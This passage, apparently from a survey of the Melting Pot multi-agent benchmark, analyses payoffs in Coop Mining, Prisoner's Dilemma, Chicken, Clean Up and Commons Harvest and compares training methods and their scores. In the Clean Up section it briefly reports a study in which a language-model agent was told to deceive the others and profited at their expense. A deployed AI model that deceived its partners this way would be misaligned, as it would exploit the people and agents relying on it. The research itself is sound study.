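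Agents may mine little gold because they prefer iron, because they miss the 3-step window or too many of them mine the same ore, or because they rarely found out during training what gold is worth.

The last explanation is plausible because an untrained agent will discover iron much sooner than gold. It picks at random among eight actions, only one of which fires the beam, but it can mine iron without a partner. Gold requires two such agents to face the same ore. If both stayed there, then after one hit the ore, the other would hit it within the next three steps about a third of the time. Random movement will usually carry them away first, so the main difficulty is getting them to the ore together. By the time they succeed, they may have learned to spend most of their time on iron, which leaves each with even fewer partners for mining gold.

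IPPO's failure with a shared reward supports this explanation, at least for short training. The incentives also support it, because even a distrustful agent should join in when an ore is flashing. But in Guo and colleagues' version, where up to four miners can share gold, agents earned 446 when each valued only its own reward and 727 when each also valued the others' rewards at a quarter of its own. Selfishness, or at least a weaker reason to look for partners, probably accounts for part of the gap.

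A log of what happens around each gold ore would help separate the explanations. *COOP²* (2026) tracks similar details for language-model agents in a crafting game where coal takes two collectors and diamonds take three. For each resource, it separately checks how many agents have the right tool, how many stand within one step and how many act at the same time. Extra helpers do no harm in that game but can in Coop Mining, so a log for Coop Mining would also have to count them.

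If the log shows that two players are rarely near the same gold ore, the problem is finding a partner. If two are often there but the second hit comes a few steps late, the problem is timing. If three or more keep firing, the problem is crowding. A player seems unwilling to cooperate when they stand next to a flashing ore, with no third player around, and turn away to mine iron.

Even then, the agent may not know what a second hit earns. Researchers could check by placing a trained agent beside a flashing ore many times. An agent that never joins has probably not learned the value of gold, since another player has already made the first hit and joining requires no trust. They could then place the agent beside an untouched ore, with a gold-mining bot on the other side. An agent that joins others but never makes the first hit is either cautious or has learned only to follow.

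Two changes to the game would test the other explanations. Researchers could lengthen the window from 3 steps to 10. If the same agents then mined far more gold, poor timing had been holding them back. Researchers could also make iron worthless while the agents practised and then restore its value, much as Yasir and colleagues did with the plants in their grid game. If the agents kept mining gold, they had previously lacked experience. If they drifted back to iron although their partners were still willing to help, they would seem to prefer iron.

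## Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Clean Up and Commons Harvest: when free riding pays

In Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, a player can gain from other players' cooperation without cooperating itself, and the safest partner to exploit is one who always cooperates. In Coop Mining and the stag hunt, by contrast, a player that can count on its partner does best by cooperating too.

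### Two payoff tables with a temptation

Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken also use the stag hunt's inventory rule. In Prisoner's Dilemma, green objects stand for cooperating and red ones for defecting:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects, but if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn by both cooperating. In the 2021 version, defecting against a cooperator earned 4, so version 2.0 doubled the gain from 1 to 2.

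Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here green objects stand for "dove", or giving way, and red ones for "hawk":

| | Partner plays dove | Partner plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays dove** | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **Player plays hawk** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, a player's best reply is always the opposite of the partner's choice. Hawk earns 5 against a dove, but against another hawk it earns 0, while dove would earn 2. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other plays dove.

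In Chicken, two players who meet repeatedly can take turns playing hawk while the other plays dove. Each then averages (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5, more than the 3 they get if both always play dove. In Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns defecting averages only 2.5, less than steady cooperation. A hawk move in Chicken can therefore be part of a fair arrangement, and a researcher who counted only dove moves would underestimate how well the players cooperate.

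However, the starting objects in each inventory change these payoffs, so taking turns beats mutual dove only if the players then collect enough objects. If both players add five objects of one kind before each encounter, taking turns averages 3.01 and mutual dove 3.06. The two are equal at six objects, and taking turns is better from seven. The suite's fixed-choice Chicken bots aim to collect at least five or seven objects, so real encounters may be on either side of break-even.

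### What it costs to test a grim reciprocator

Both games include grim reciprocators like those in the stag hunt, which stop cooperating for good after one or more defections, or strikes. In Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with such a bot earns 50 × 3 = 150 over 50 encounters, assuming pure choices. If it defects in the first encounter with a one-strike bot, it earns 5, then 1 from mutual defection in each of the other 49, for a total of 54. A two-strike bot would keep cooperating after a single defection, and the agent would earn 5 + 49 × 3 = 152.

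Testing the partner's tolerance therefore either gains the agent 2 points or loses it 96. If the agent knows only that it faces one of these two bots, it should defect only if it is at least 98% sure that the bot allows a first strike. With five objects added to the inventories, the three totals become about 142, 73 and 143, so the possible gain and loss are smaller, but the agent must be about as sure as before. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that one defection would gain points against the two-strike bot but still advise steady cooperation, because the agent cannot know which bot it has met.

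Defecting is more likely to benefit an agent when little time remains. It gains the agent 2 points immediately but loses it 2 in every later encounter, so it raises the agent's expected total only if the agent expects fewer than one more encounter. Episodes in the 2021 version always lasted 1,000 steps, and Leibo and colleagues suggested cooperating until near the end and then defecting. Version 2.0 mostly prevents this by ending episodes at random. Even at step 1,000, a pair that meets 50 times in 2,000 steps can expect more than 20 further encounters.

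In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told people they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots with a grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. The study varied the chance that the game would continue. People cooperated in the first round more often than theory predicted, and more often when the game was likely to last longer. Some later defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. Others defected and then tried to cooperate again, which makes little sense against a grim strategy. People who did better on a measure of cognition made this mistake less often. Melting Pot agents have a harder task because they must also work out what kind of partner they have.

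In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had two copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of moves flipped at random. In one game without messages, the agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". The other retaliated, and the two then tried to return to cooperation at different times. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. Neither was a grim reciprocator at the start, so a single test can lose an agent its cooperative partner even if that partner would have been willing to forgive.

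A provoked grim reciprocator does less damage in Chicken, where the agent can give way. After one early hawk move against a one-strike bot, the agent should play dove for the remaining 49 encounters, for a total of 5 + 49 × 2 = 103. The bot then earns 5 each time, more than it did while both played dove, so it gains by retaliating, and an agent's aggression can end up raising its partner's score.

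### Tit-for-tat and partners that need persuading

An agent should respond to a tit-for-tat bot differently in the two games. In Prisoner's Dilemma, it should always cooperate and ignore the occasional mistaken defection by one version of the bot. In Chicken, Agapiou and colleagues advise the agent to alternate. The bot opens with dove, so the agent plays hawk. The bot then copies hawk while the agent plays dove, and they keep swapping. With pure choices, each earns 175 over 50 encounters instead of 150.

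This also makes the opening move in Chicken risky. Opening with hawk gains 25 points with tit-for-tat but loses 47 with a one-strike grim reciprocator. When the partner must be one of these two, opening with hawk raises the expected score only if tit-for-tat is at least 65% likely. Both partners reply with hawk, so the agent can't tell them apart from their first reply, but it can then play dove and see how the partner responds.

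In two scenarios of each game, the partner starts by exploiting the agent and switches to tit-for-tat only if the agent punishes it. A defection in Prisoner's Dilemma cuts an exploiter's reward from 5 to 1, whereas an agent in the stag hunt can hardly hurt its partner. Suppose the agent cooperates first, defects once, and then goes back to cooperating. If one defection is enough to make the partner switch, the agent earns 0, 1 and 0 in the first three encounters and 3 in each of the other 47, for a total of 142. An agent that always cooperates earns nothing, and one that cooperates once and then always defects earns 49.

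The agent therefore needs to both retaliate and forgive, in the right order. Scenarios in which a partner cooperates for a while and then starts defecting test whether the agent forgives too readily. An agent that occasionally tries cooperating again loses only 1 point for each failed attempt with a committed defector.

### Clean Up: a benefit nobody can withhold

In Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can withhold cooperation from a partner who defects. Clean Up has seven players and a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up steadily in a nearby river, and apples grow more slowly as it rises, until they stop growing altogether. Players can remove pollution only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard to do it and earn nothing while they are away.

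Suppose two of seven players clean and the other five share the orchard's 70 apples equally, getting 14 each. If one cleaner leaves to eat, production falls to 30 and the six eaters get 5 each. The player who left gains 5 apples, but each of the original eaters loses 9 and the group loses 40. If the last cleaner leaves too, everyone soon has nothing. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) compares the rewards of players who clean and eat with those of players who only eat, to check that its five-player version of Clean Up is a social dilemma. It also varies whether players are anonymous, because a reputation for cleaning is useful only if others can recognise the cleaner.

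The nine Clean Up scenarios include free riders, turn-takers and reciprocators. In the scenario with three free riders, Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal agents could clean at once, which would produce more apples than the free riders can eat before the cleaners return. Players can also use a beam to remove others from the game for 50 steps, but nothing they do can make a free rider clean.

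Turn-taking bots alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating, and the agents do best if some of them clean while the bots eat. In one scenario the bots eat first, and an agent that quickly gives up on partners that look selfish will do badly because it gives up before the bots start cleaning.

In Clean Up, apples grow best when two players clean the river, but the ordinary reciprocator cleans only when two others are already cleaning, so it is always the third cleaner. Leibo and colleagues described how an otherwise sensible agent can fail with such a bot. If the agent has learned to return to the orchard whenever more than two players are cleaning, it leaves when the bot arrives. The bot then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and the remaining player can't keep the river clean alone. The group does better with three cleaners, even though two would be enough.

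In one Clean Up scenario, free riding pays after a good start. Two focal agents join five suspicious reciprocators, bots that each wait for three others to clean before they start. Once all five bots are cleaning, each sees four others cleaning and continues, so the focal agents can spend the rest of the episode eating. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal agents need to start the process with at least three cleaners, but there are only two focal agents, so by the rule as described, a bot would already have to be cleaning.

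Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested a simpler game of this kind, in which four language-model agents chose each round between harvesting and cleaning. They instructed one agent to deceive the others for its own benefit and the other three to be benevolent. Without messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 per round and each of the others 2.14. When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent earned 7.13 and each of the others 1.38. Deception had worked badly in the prisoner's dilemma because partners learned to withhold cooperation. Cleaners cannot withhold the benefits of a clean river from a deceiver, since everyone shares them. Melting Pot has no messages, so the result without messages is the closer comparison.

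Too much cleaning can also hurt the group. When agents could exchange messages, three neutral agents and one benevolent agent earned a total of 8.38 per round, compared with 11.27 for the three benevolent agents and their deceptive partner. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the low total to honest agents who cleaned so much that they left apples unharvested. A free rider adds to the group's total return by collecting apples, so that total alone doesn't measure how fairly the members shared the work.

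### Commons Harvest: eating the apples that would regrow

Nobody has to do any unpaid work in Commons Harvest. Players simply have to leave enough apples on the trees. Each apple is worth 1 to whoever eats it, and the chance that it regrows depends on how many apples remain within two cells:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
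| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Suppose a patch has five trees arranged in a plus sign, each close enough to affect all the others. If players always leave three apples and eat new ones as soon as they appear, the two empty trees together produce about 50 apples in 1,000 steps. If they leave two apples, the three empty trees produce only 15. If they leave one, the four empty trees produce 4, and if they eat the last one, no more apples grow in that patch.

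A single player has no reason to take the third apple. It would gain 1 apple now but lose the 3.3 or so new apples it could have eaten during the roughly 67 steps the patch needs to recover. If seven players share the patch equally, each loses only a seventh of those apples, or about 0.5. The player who takes the third apple then ends up about 0.5 ahead if everyone waits for the patch to recover, while the group ends up about 2.3 worse off.

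That calculation assumes the other players are patient. If they aren't, restraint is even less attractive, because a player who leaves an apple can't be sure it will still be there later. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a lone player would never eat the last apple except near the end of an episode, but a player in a group may eat it before somebody else does. Commons Harvest therefore combines the greed of Prisoner's Dilemma with the fear of the stag hunt.

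In the two scenarios on the Open map, five focal agents share the apples with two bots that harvest too much. The bots readily zap other players in one scenario and never do so in the other. The focal agents have to limit their own harvesting and also zap any bot that comes too close to a patch, because restraint alone would leave more apples for the bots to eat.

Agents may over-harvest in Commons Harvest because they haven't learned how apples regrow, not because they are greedy. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, built simplified versions of the game in which agents can see the whole map. In the larger one, with four agents and three groups of apples, agents that acted at random ate the last apple in all 50 test episodes, and agents trained only on what they ate themselves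 did so in 25. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to look at when and where agents eat.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then ranked sample episodes by how well the group withstood disruptions, derived a shared reward from those rankings and added it to each agent's reward for eating. Agents trained this way ate the last apple in only 6 of the 50 episodes. They also ate more, 22.9 apples on average compared with 16.7 for the selfishly trained agents. In the smaller, two-agent game, they ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. The agents were tested with their training companions, so the results show that incentives can prevent depletion within a group, but not how restrained agents would cope with greedy agents they hadn't trained with.

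In OpenSocialJax, which adds hidden rules to both games, Guo and colleagues put five different language models in one group. In the cleaning game, the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning although two of the others almost stopped. It earned far less than it had in a group made up only of Opus 5.5 agents, but the river stayed usable. In the harvesting game, the same model soon stopped limiting its harvest, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the group stripped the orchard as quickly as most single-model groups had. There were only three episodes of each game, but the contrast follows from the rules. One player can do extra cleaning for others, but can't keep apples on the trees if the other four keep eating them.

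### Private orchards on the Closed and Partnership maps

On the Closed and Partnership maps, players can instead protect the apples by keeping others out. The apples on the Closed map grow in rooms with a single entrance. An agent that guards the entrance with its zapping beam can leave apples unpicked without losing them to others, so restraint serves its own interest. Agapiou and colleagues describe this as turning a hard problem for a group into several easier problems for individuals.

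Two of the four Closed scenarios use pacifist bots, which never zap but harvest too much if they get into a room. The other two use bots that zap and, once they control a room, harvest sustainably. In each pair, one scenario has two focal agents that start inside rooms, while the other has five, three of which start outside. An agent inside a room raises its score by shutting out everyone else, even players that would have harvested sustainably.

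On the Partnership map, two players start inside a shared orchard, and each has to trust the other to guard one entrance and not eat too much. A player who leaves can get back in only through a narrow corridor, where a guard can easily zap it. In one scenario, a focal agent works with the bots that learned not to cross the middle. In another, the bots are much quicker to zap. In three more, both players who start inside are focal agents, so they don't have to trust a stranger.

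Partnership thus tests cooperation between two players, but that cooperation mostly means keeping the others out. The Closed map requires even less cooperation for a good score, since a single agent can guard a room and manage its own apples. If the same training method produces agents that harvest sustainably on the Closed map but strip the Open one, they have probably learned how apples regrow but have no reason to leave them for others. Agents that strip both maps have a more basic problem, since they fail to conserve apples even where they could keep them for themselves.

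### Does the score reward exploitation?

As in Coins, the official score favours exploitation when the partner cooperates unconditionally. Over 50 Prisoner's Dilemma encounters with pure choices, an agent that always cooperates earns 150, as does its partner. If the agent always defects, it earns 250 and the partner earns nothing. The focal per-capita return rises by two-thirds, although the pair's total falls from 300 to 250. The exploiter that normally sets the top of the scale can also defect, so even a perfectly cooperative agent may get a mediocre score.

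Clumsy play can also score well here. If a cooperating bot has collected five green objects, an agent that has done the same earns 2.84, while one that has collected equal numbers of red and green earns 3.50 because the red objects let it exploit the bot. In the eight-player version, cooperators are also at a disadvantage because the seven bots use up the green objects.

Leibo and colleagues accepted this in 2021, writing that a "rational" visitor should exploit the cooperators. Agapiou and colleagues give a fuller answer in version 2.0. Constant defection is best only if the agent knows that its partner will never retaliate, and under test conditions it doesn't know this. The same opening move could ruin its relationship with a grim reciprocator. What an agent should do therefore depends on all the partners it might meet, and several of them reward cooperation:

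| Partner over 50 encounters | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects | Agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 50 | 49 |
| **One-strike grim reciprocator** | 150 | 54 | 150 |
| **Two-strike grim reciprocator** | 150 | 58 | 150 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 150 | 54 | 150 |
| **Average** | 120 | 93 | 130 |

An agent could try to exploit cooperators and still cooperate with reciprocators by defecting until its partner retaliates and then offering to cooperate. This would earn 250 from an unconditional cooperator, 147 from tit-for-tat, and 53 or 57 from the two grim reciprocators. Of the ten two-player scenarios, one uses unconditional cooperators, another mixes them with other partners across episodes, two use grim reciprocators, and two use tit-for-tat. If cooperators appear in half the episodes of the mixed scenario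 and the tit-for-tat bots make no errors, this policy averages about 142 with these partners, compared with 150 for steady cooperation.

The designers' answer therefore holds for these scenarios, but only narrowly. If more than about a third of these partners were unconditional cooperators, instead of 27%, an agent would gain by testing them. Agents also learn what to expect from their training companions, not from the hidden mix of bots, so a group that rarely retaliates could teach its members that defection is safe.

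A high score doesn't show that an agent cooperated, even though a sensible agent should start by cooperating. An agent that defects against everyone still gets the top score with unconditional cooperators. Researchers should therefore report those scenarios separately and check what the partners earned. Good scores with the grim and tit-for-tat bots in Prisoner's Dilemma are better evidence of cooperation, because an agent can't earn them by exploiting its partner for long.

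Taking advantage of a partner doesn't always reduce the total. In Chicken, an agent that plays hawk instead of dove against a constant dove raises the pair's total from 6 to 7, though it takes 5 of the 7 itself. In one Clean Up scenario, four altruistic bots keep the river clean and rarely eat. Agapiou and colleagues note that the three visitors serve the whole group best by eating the apples, since more cleaning would add little and the fruit would otherwise go to waste. Because the selfish choice also helps the group here, the score doesn't show whether an agent noticed that the river needed no more cleaning or simply never cleans.

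## How learning algorithms have scored

In DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 trials, standard learning algorithms beat random play in most of the games but still had plenty of room for improvement. Later researchers got better results mainly by letting agents share part of their reward or by training them with more varied partners. The scores are hard to compare, though, because some agents played with the official bots and others only with the agents they had trained with.

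### The trials of 2021 and 2022

Agapiou and colleagues compared three algorithms for Melting Pot 2.0. ACB ("actor-critic baseline") is a standard method in which a critic predicts future reward, and an actor makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. V-MPO learns mainly from the actions that turned out best and limits how far the policy can change in one update. OPRE, which Vezhnevets and colleagues designed for games with several players, learns a set of behaviours and a rule for choosing among them in response to the other players.

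The developers also trained prosocial versions, which learn from the group's average reward. Averaged over the whole suite, with three training runs of a billion steps each per game, ACB did best, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In 2021, with only one training run per game, V-MPO had done best, followed by OPRE and then A3C, the developers' earlier name for ACB.

Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to PopArt, a neural network layer that rescales rewards during training so that the same training settings work for games with very different reward sizes. V-MPO already had this layer in 2021, but ACB and OPRE gained it only for version 2.0. OPRE still fell to last place. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the layer may have helped OPRE less, that the new scenarios may be harder for it, or that a change in the computing setup may have affected the two algorithms differently. They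 also gave OPRE's critic an average of what the other players saw, which probably loses useful detail in large groups.

The ranking isn't very informative about cooperation. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found that all three algorithms did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and that V-MPO did better than the other two in competitive games such as King of the Hill. The developers also didn't tune each algorithm carefully for version 2.0, and they present the results as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods can do.

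Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) provide a partial check from outside DeepMind in *marl-jax*. They published open code for OPRE and for an actor-critic method with the same core algorithm as ACB, and tested both on official scenarios. The actor-critic agents beat OPRE in all ten Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, averaging 91 points to OPRE's 53. They had also outscored OPRE by 107 to 38 with their training companions, so their advantage probably came from learning the game better, not from handling strangers better. OPRE won all five scenarios of a rock-paper-scissors game, where it helps to have a different response for each kind of opponent.

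### Selfish or prosocial training?

Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones on average in both sets of trials, but the version 2.0 results varied a lot by game. Prosocial agents did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, in Stag Hunt, and on the Open and Partnership maps of Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, they were the only agents that did significantly better than random. In most of these games, selfish learners tend to leave one another worse off. Prosocial agents did not do best on the Closed map of Commons Harvest, where restraint already serves an agent's own interest.

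One reason for the poor average is that a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If seven agents earn equal amounts and each learns from the group's average, six-sevenths of each agent's reward comes from what the others did. An agent that stops working loses only a seventh of its reward, so it may not learn that its work matters. Both DeepMind teams mention such "lazy agents" as a likely cause of the low scores.

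Prosocial agents may also do poorly with strangers. In the 2021 trials, prosocial OPRE and A3C agents did about as well as the selfish versions during training in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, but scored closer to random in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

This can't be the whole explanation for Stag Hunt. The 2021 version had three kinds of bot, and only the hare players should have caused problems for an agent that always brought stag. Chance may have played a part, since there was only one training run. In version 2.0, with three runs and many more scenarios, Stag Hunt was one of the games in which prosocial agents did best.

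Both teams concluded that a good agent has to balance its own interests against the group's, depending on the situation. Neither team trained agents with rewards between purely selfish and fully shared.

### Sharing only part of the reward

Guo and colleagues tried such mixtures in SocialJax, their faster rewrite of nine of the games. In a method called reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other players. In a group of n players, agent i learns from:

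**Uᵢ = s rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × Σ rⱼ**

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and the sum runs over all the other players j. Guo and colleagues describe each mixture by how much an agent values another player's reward compared with its own. At a ratio of 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it values everyone's reward equally. These are the average returns for six of the games:

| Game | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
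|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| **Coop Mining** | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| **Coins** | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| **Commons Harvest: Closed** | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |

Some reward sharing helps in every game, but the best amount varies. In Clean Up, agents at a ratio of 1/2 earned nearly twice as much as agents with a fully shared reward. With seven players, each agent at this ratio keeps a quarter of its own reward and receives an eighth of each other player's. An agent that stops working in a group of equal earners then loses a quarter of its reward instead of a seventh, so it can learn more easily from its own actions. Cleaning is still worthwhile if the others together gain more than two apples for each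 one the cleaner gives up.

Guo and colleagues also counted the river tiles that the agents cleaned. The count was about the same for the half-shared and fully shared groups, at 107 and 110, so the difference in their returns probably came from harvesting. This fits the lazy-agent explanation, since an agent with a fully shared reward has little reason to fetch an apple that another agent would otherwise eat.

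On the Open map of Commons Harvest, by contrast, a little sharing made almost no difference, and full sharing worked best. Guo and colleagues point out that restraint is harder when no walls separate the apples. Agents needed less sharing on the Closed map, as in the version 2.0 trials.

The Coins result is a clear advance on 2022, when none of the developers' agents, selfish or prosocial, learned to cooperate in that game. In SocialJax, agents with a fully shared reward collected about 164 coins of their own colour and had a return of 164, so they must have left nearly all of their partner's coins alone. It is hard to say why they succeeded where the earlier prosocial agents failed, because the setups differed. For example, the SocialJax agents saw a grid of numbers instead of an image, and SocialJax can train all the agents in a game as copies of one network, whereas DeepMind trained separate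 networks.

None of these scores come from official scenarios, because the agents played only with their training companions. Guo and colleagues did mix agents from different groups in one experiment, to check that their games were social dilemmas. They took cooperators from a group with a fully shared reward and defectors from a selfish group, and varied the number of each. On the Open map, a single defector was enough to do severe harm, because it ate the last apple in one patch after another. The cooperators had learned to leave apples on the trees but evidently not to defend them. On the Closed map, severe harm took more than one defector, because a player who has stripped one room must find the entrance to the other.

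Agents that earn a high return in SocialJax could therefore still do badly in the official Open scenarios, where two of the seven players are greedy bots. Training returns don't show whether agents trained at a ratio of 1/2 would do better or worse with such partners.

### Collaborative Cooking: a failure to learn the game

Some of the lowest scores in the suite come from Collaborative Cooking, a set of seven kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*. Players put tomatoes into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. In some kitchens one player could do all of this alone, but more slowly, while in one kitchen neither player can reach everything needed.

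The two-player scenarios pair the agent with a skilled chef, a half-trained apprentice or, in some kitchens, a bot that never moves. In the Cramped kitchen, for example, the skilled chef concentrates on filling the pot, so the agent should plate and deliver the soup, then immediately step out of the way.

In the version 2.0 trials, all the trained agents scored close to random in these games. With the skilled chef, they did worse than the random agent, which mostly stayed out of the way.

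The scenarios with a motionless partner suggest that the agents failed at cooking rather than at cooperating. In these scenarios, the agent only has to notice that no help is coming and cook by itself. In the Asymmetric, Circuit and Cramped kitchens, even the exploiters, which trained on exactly this task for a billion steps, did no better than random. Since these agents couldn't make soup alone, we can learn almost nothing about teamwork from their scores with a partner.

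The scores are probably low because the reward arrives only at the end of a long series of steps, which an untrained agent almost never completes by accident. Most earlier studies of these kitchens gave agents a bonus for intermediate steps during training. Melting Pot includes such a bonus, but Agapiou and colleagues left it off to treat all the games the same way, and they say this is why the scores look so low. The learning algorithms themselves were not the cause, since the developers used V-MPO to train the skilled chefs in at least two of the kitchens, presumably with extra rewards.

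Later work in Overcooked-AI, the program that introduced the five two-player kitchens, supports this reading. Wang and colleagues trained agents in four of those kitchens and tested them in the fifth, Coordination Ring. Their method, MRDG, averaged 205 points, and the three methods they compared it with averaged between 155 and 162. Those scores aren't on Melting Pot's scale, but they show that agents can learn the task and apply some of what they learned in a kitchen they haven't seen.

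### Practice with more varied partners

In the matrix games, agents usually learn the task but get used to their companions' habits. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, tried to prevent this by having agents practise with earlier versions of one another. RPM, or "ranked policy memory", works in four steps:

1. After each training update, it measures how much reward the current agents earn.
2. It saves their policies in a memory, grouped by that reward.
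3. At the start of a new episode, with a probability of one half, it replaces every player's policy with a saved one. For each player, it first draws a reward group at random and then a policy from that group.
4. The agents learn from the resulting episodes, in which beginners, average players and experts mix.

The grouping matters because most saved policies can come from early in training, so drawing from all of them equally would select mostly poorly trained ones. In Stag Hunt, the memory held over 600 policies with low rewards. When Qiu and colleagues ignored the groups, the test score fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in Pure Coordination, but only from 10.56 to 9.78 in Prisoner's Dilemma.

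Qiu and colleagues trained agents on six games for 200 million steps and tested them in one official 2021 scenario per game. They report that RPM improved the scores of MAPPO, the standard method it builds on, by up to about 402% on average. This percentage may overstate the gain, because MAPPO scored so poorly in several games that even a modest improvement produced a large percentage increase.

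The choice of scenarios is a bigger problem, because an agent with one fixed habit in each game could get a high score in all six tests without telling one partner from another. In Chicken, the seven bots always play dove, so the agent should always play hawk. In Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate, so it should defect. In Clean Up, four bots clean the river, so it should just eat. In Stag Hunt, all seven bots play stag, so it should too. In the two coordination games, seven focal agents meet a single bot, so they can do well by keeping to their own convention. The results show that RPM agents play better with these unfamiliar bots, but not that they adapt to whoever they meet.

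RPM's score also depends on how finely it groups the policies. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the score dropped from 10.56 to 4.24 when the groups were too wide. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good width takes several attempts. If they judged those attempts by test scores, RPM had an advantage over ordinary entrants. For version 2.0, the DeepMind team chose its settings without looking at how agents did with unfamiliar partners.

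MRDG, which keeps a store of policies much like RPM's, led in all six games that Wang and colleagues tested. They trained it for 500 million steps and compared it with RPM and with CSP and ODITS, which come from research on joining unknown teammates in purely cooperative tasks. The rewards for the four games other than Pure and Rationalizable Coordination were:

| Method | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Clean Up |
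|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MRDG** | 14.6 | 12.3 | 34 | 233 |
| **RPM** | 13.7 | 9.8 | 27 | 152 |
| **CSP** | 2.6 | 6.1 | 26 | 87 |
| **ODITS** | 2.4 | 5.6 | 20 | 18 |

MRDG's lead over RPM in Stag Hunt is smaller than the variation between training runs, but its leads in Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up are clearer. The second network, which adjusts the agent's policy during play, seems to matter most. Removing it cut MRDG's reward to 7.0 in Stag Hunt and 6.7 in Prisoner's Dilemma, a larger drop than removing any other part caused.

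Wang and colleagues say that the other three methods scored lower in Chicken because they tended towards mutual cooperation. MRDG scored higher partly by choosing when to take advantage of its partners.

The agents in this study seem more likely to have trained on all six games and met only new partners in the test than to have trained on five games and been tested on the sixth. RPM scored 0.66 in Pure Coordination, 9.8 in Prisoner's Dilemma and 13.7 in Stag Hunt, close to the 0.76, 10.56 and roughly 14 that Qiu and colleagues reported for agents that had trained on each of these games. An agent that had never seen a game couldn't know what its objects were worth, so it would probably have scored lower.

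### Which scores are comparable?

It is not even clear which partners MRDG was tested with. Wang and colleagues refer to Melting Pot's evaluation scenarios, but also say that the test partners may include policies from MRDG's own memory that were held out of training. Such partners would probably be easier to play with than the official bots, because they came from MRDG's own training process.

The main studies differ in whom the agents played with and in what the score measures:

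| Study | Partners when scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agapiou and colleagues | Official bots, in all scenarios | Focal return, rescaled by the worst and best agents |
| Mehta and colleagues | Official bots, in a few games | Focal return |
| Qiu and colleagues | Official 2021 bots, one scenario per game | Focal return |
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear, one scenario per game | Reward per episode |
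| Guo and colleagues | Training companions, on different maps | Return in training |
| Toledo and Prorok | Training companions | Shared reward, rescaled from 0 to 1 |

Scores can differ even with the same partners and the same named game, because the payoffs can change between versions. Qiu and colleagues used the 2021 version of Prisoner's Dilemma, while Wang and colleagues used the later payoffs, which make defecting more tempting. RPM's scores of 10.56 in one study and 9.8 in the other are therefore only roughly comparable.

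Training length varies even more, from 500,000 steps for Toledo and Prorok to a billion for DeepMind, largely because long runs take so much computing time. Guo and colleagues estimate that a billion steps of Coins take about 150 or 1,300 hours in the original suite, depending on the training software, on a machine with one graphics card and 14 processor cores. SocialJax needs less than three hours on the same machine. A low score after a short run may therefore be due more to a researcher's limited computing budget than to the algorithm.

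Some recent studies use the games for other purposes. Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, trained computer-game characters with different personalities on Commons Harvest (for a million steps), Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma. The study mainly tested whether a second network could recognise a character's personality from its behaviour. The network picked the right personality out of ten between 56% and 69% of the time, but this doesn't measure whether the characters cooperated.

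Hong also changed the rewards. On the Open map, ordinary agents ate all the apples and ended up with nothing, but they kept earning some reward when Hong added a tenth of the group's average reward to each agent's own. In SocialJax, agents that valued one another's rewards at a quarter of their own did hardly any better on the Open map than selfish ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because the maps, the agents' view and the length of training all differ, but neither reliably shows how much sharing the original game needs.

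The October 2026 test of PIP in Coop Mining is the most useful of the newest results for comparison because it used the official bots. It supports a ranking of three methods in the two-player version, but its scores can't be compared with DeepMind's, which come from groups of six.

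## The 2023 contest and what its winners revealed

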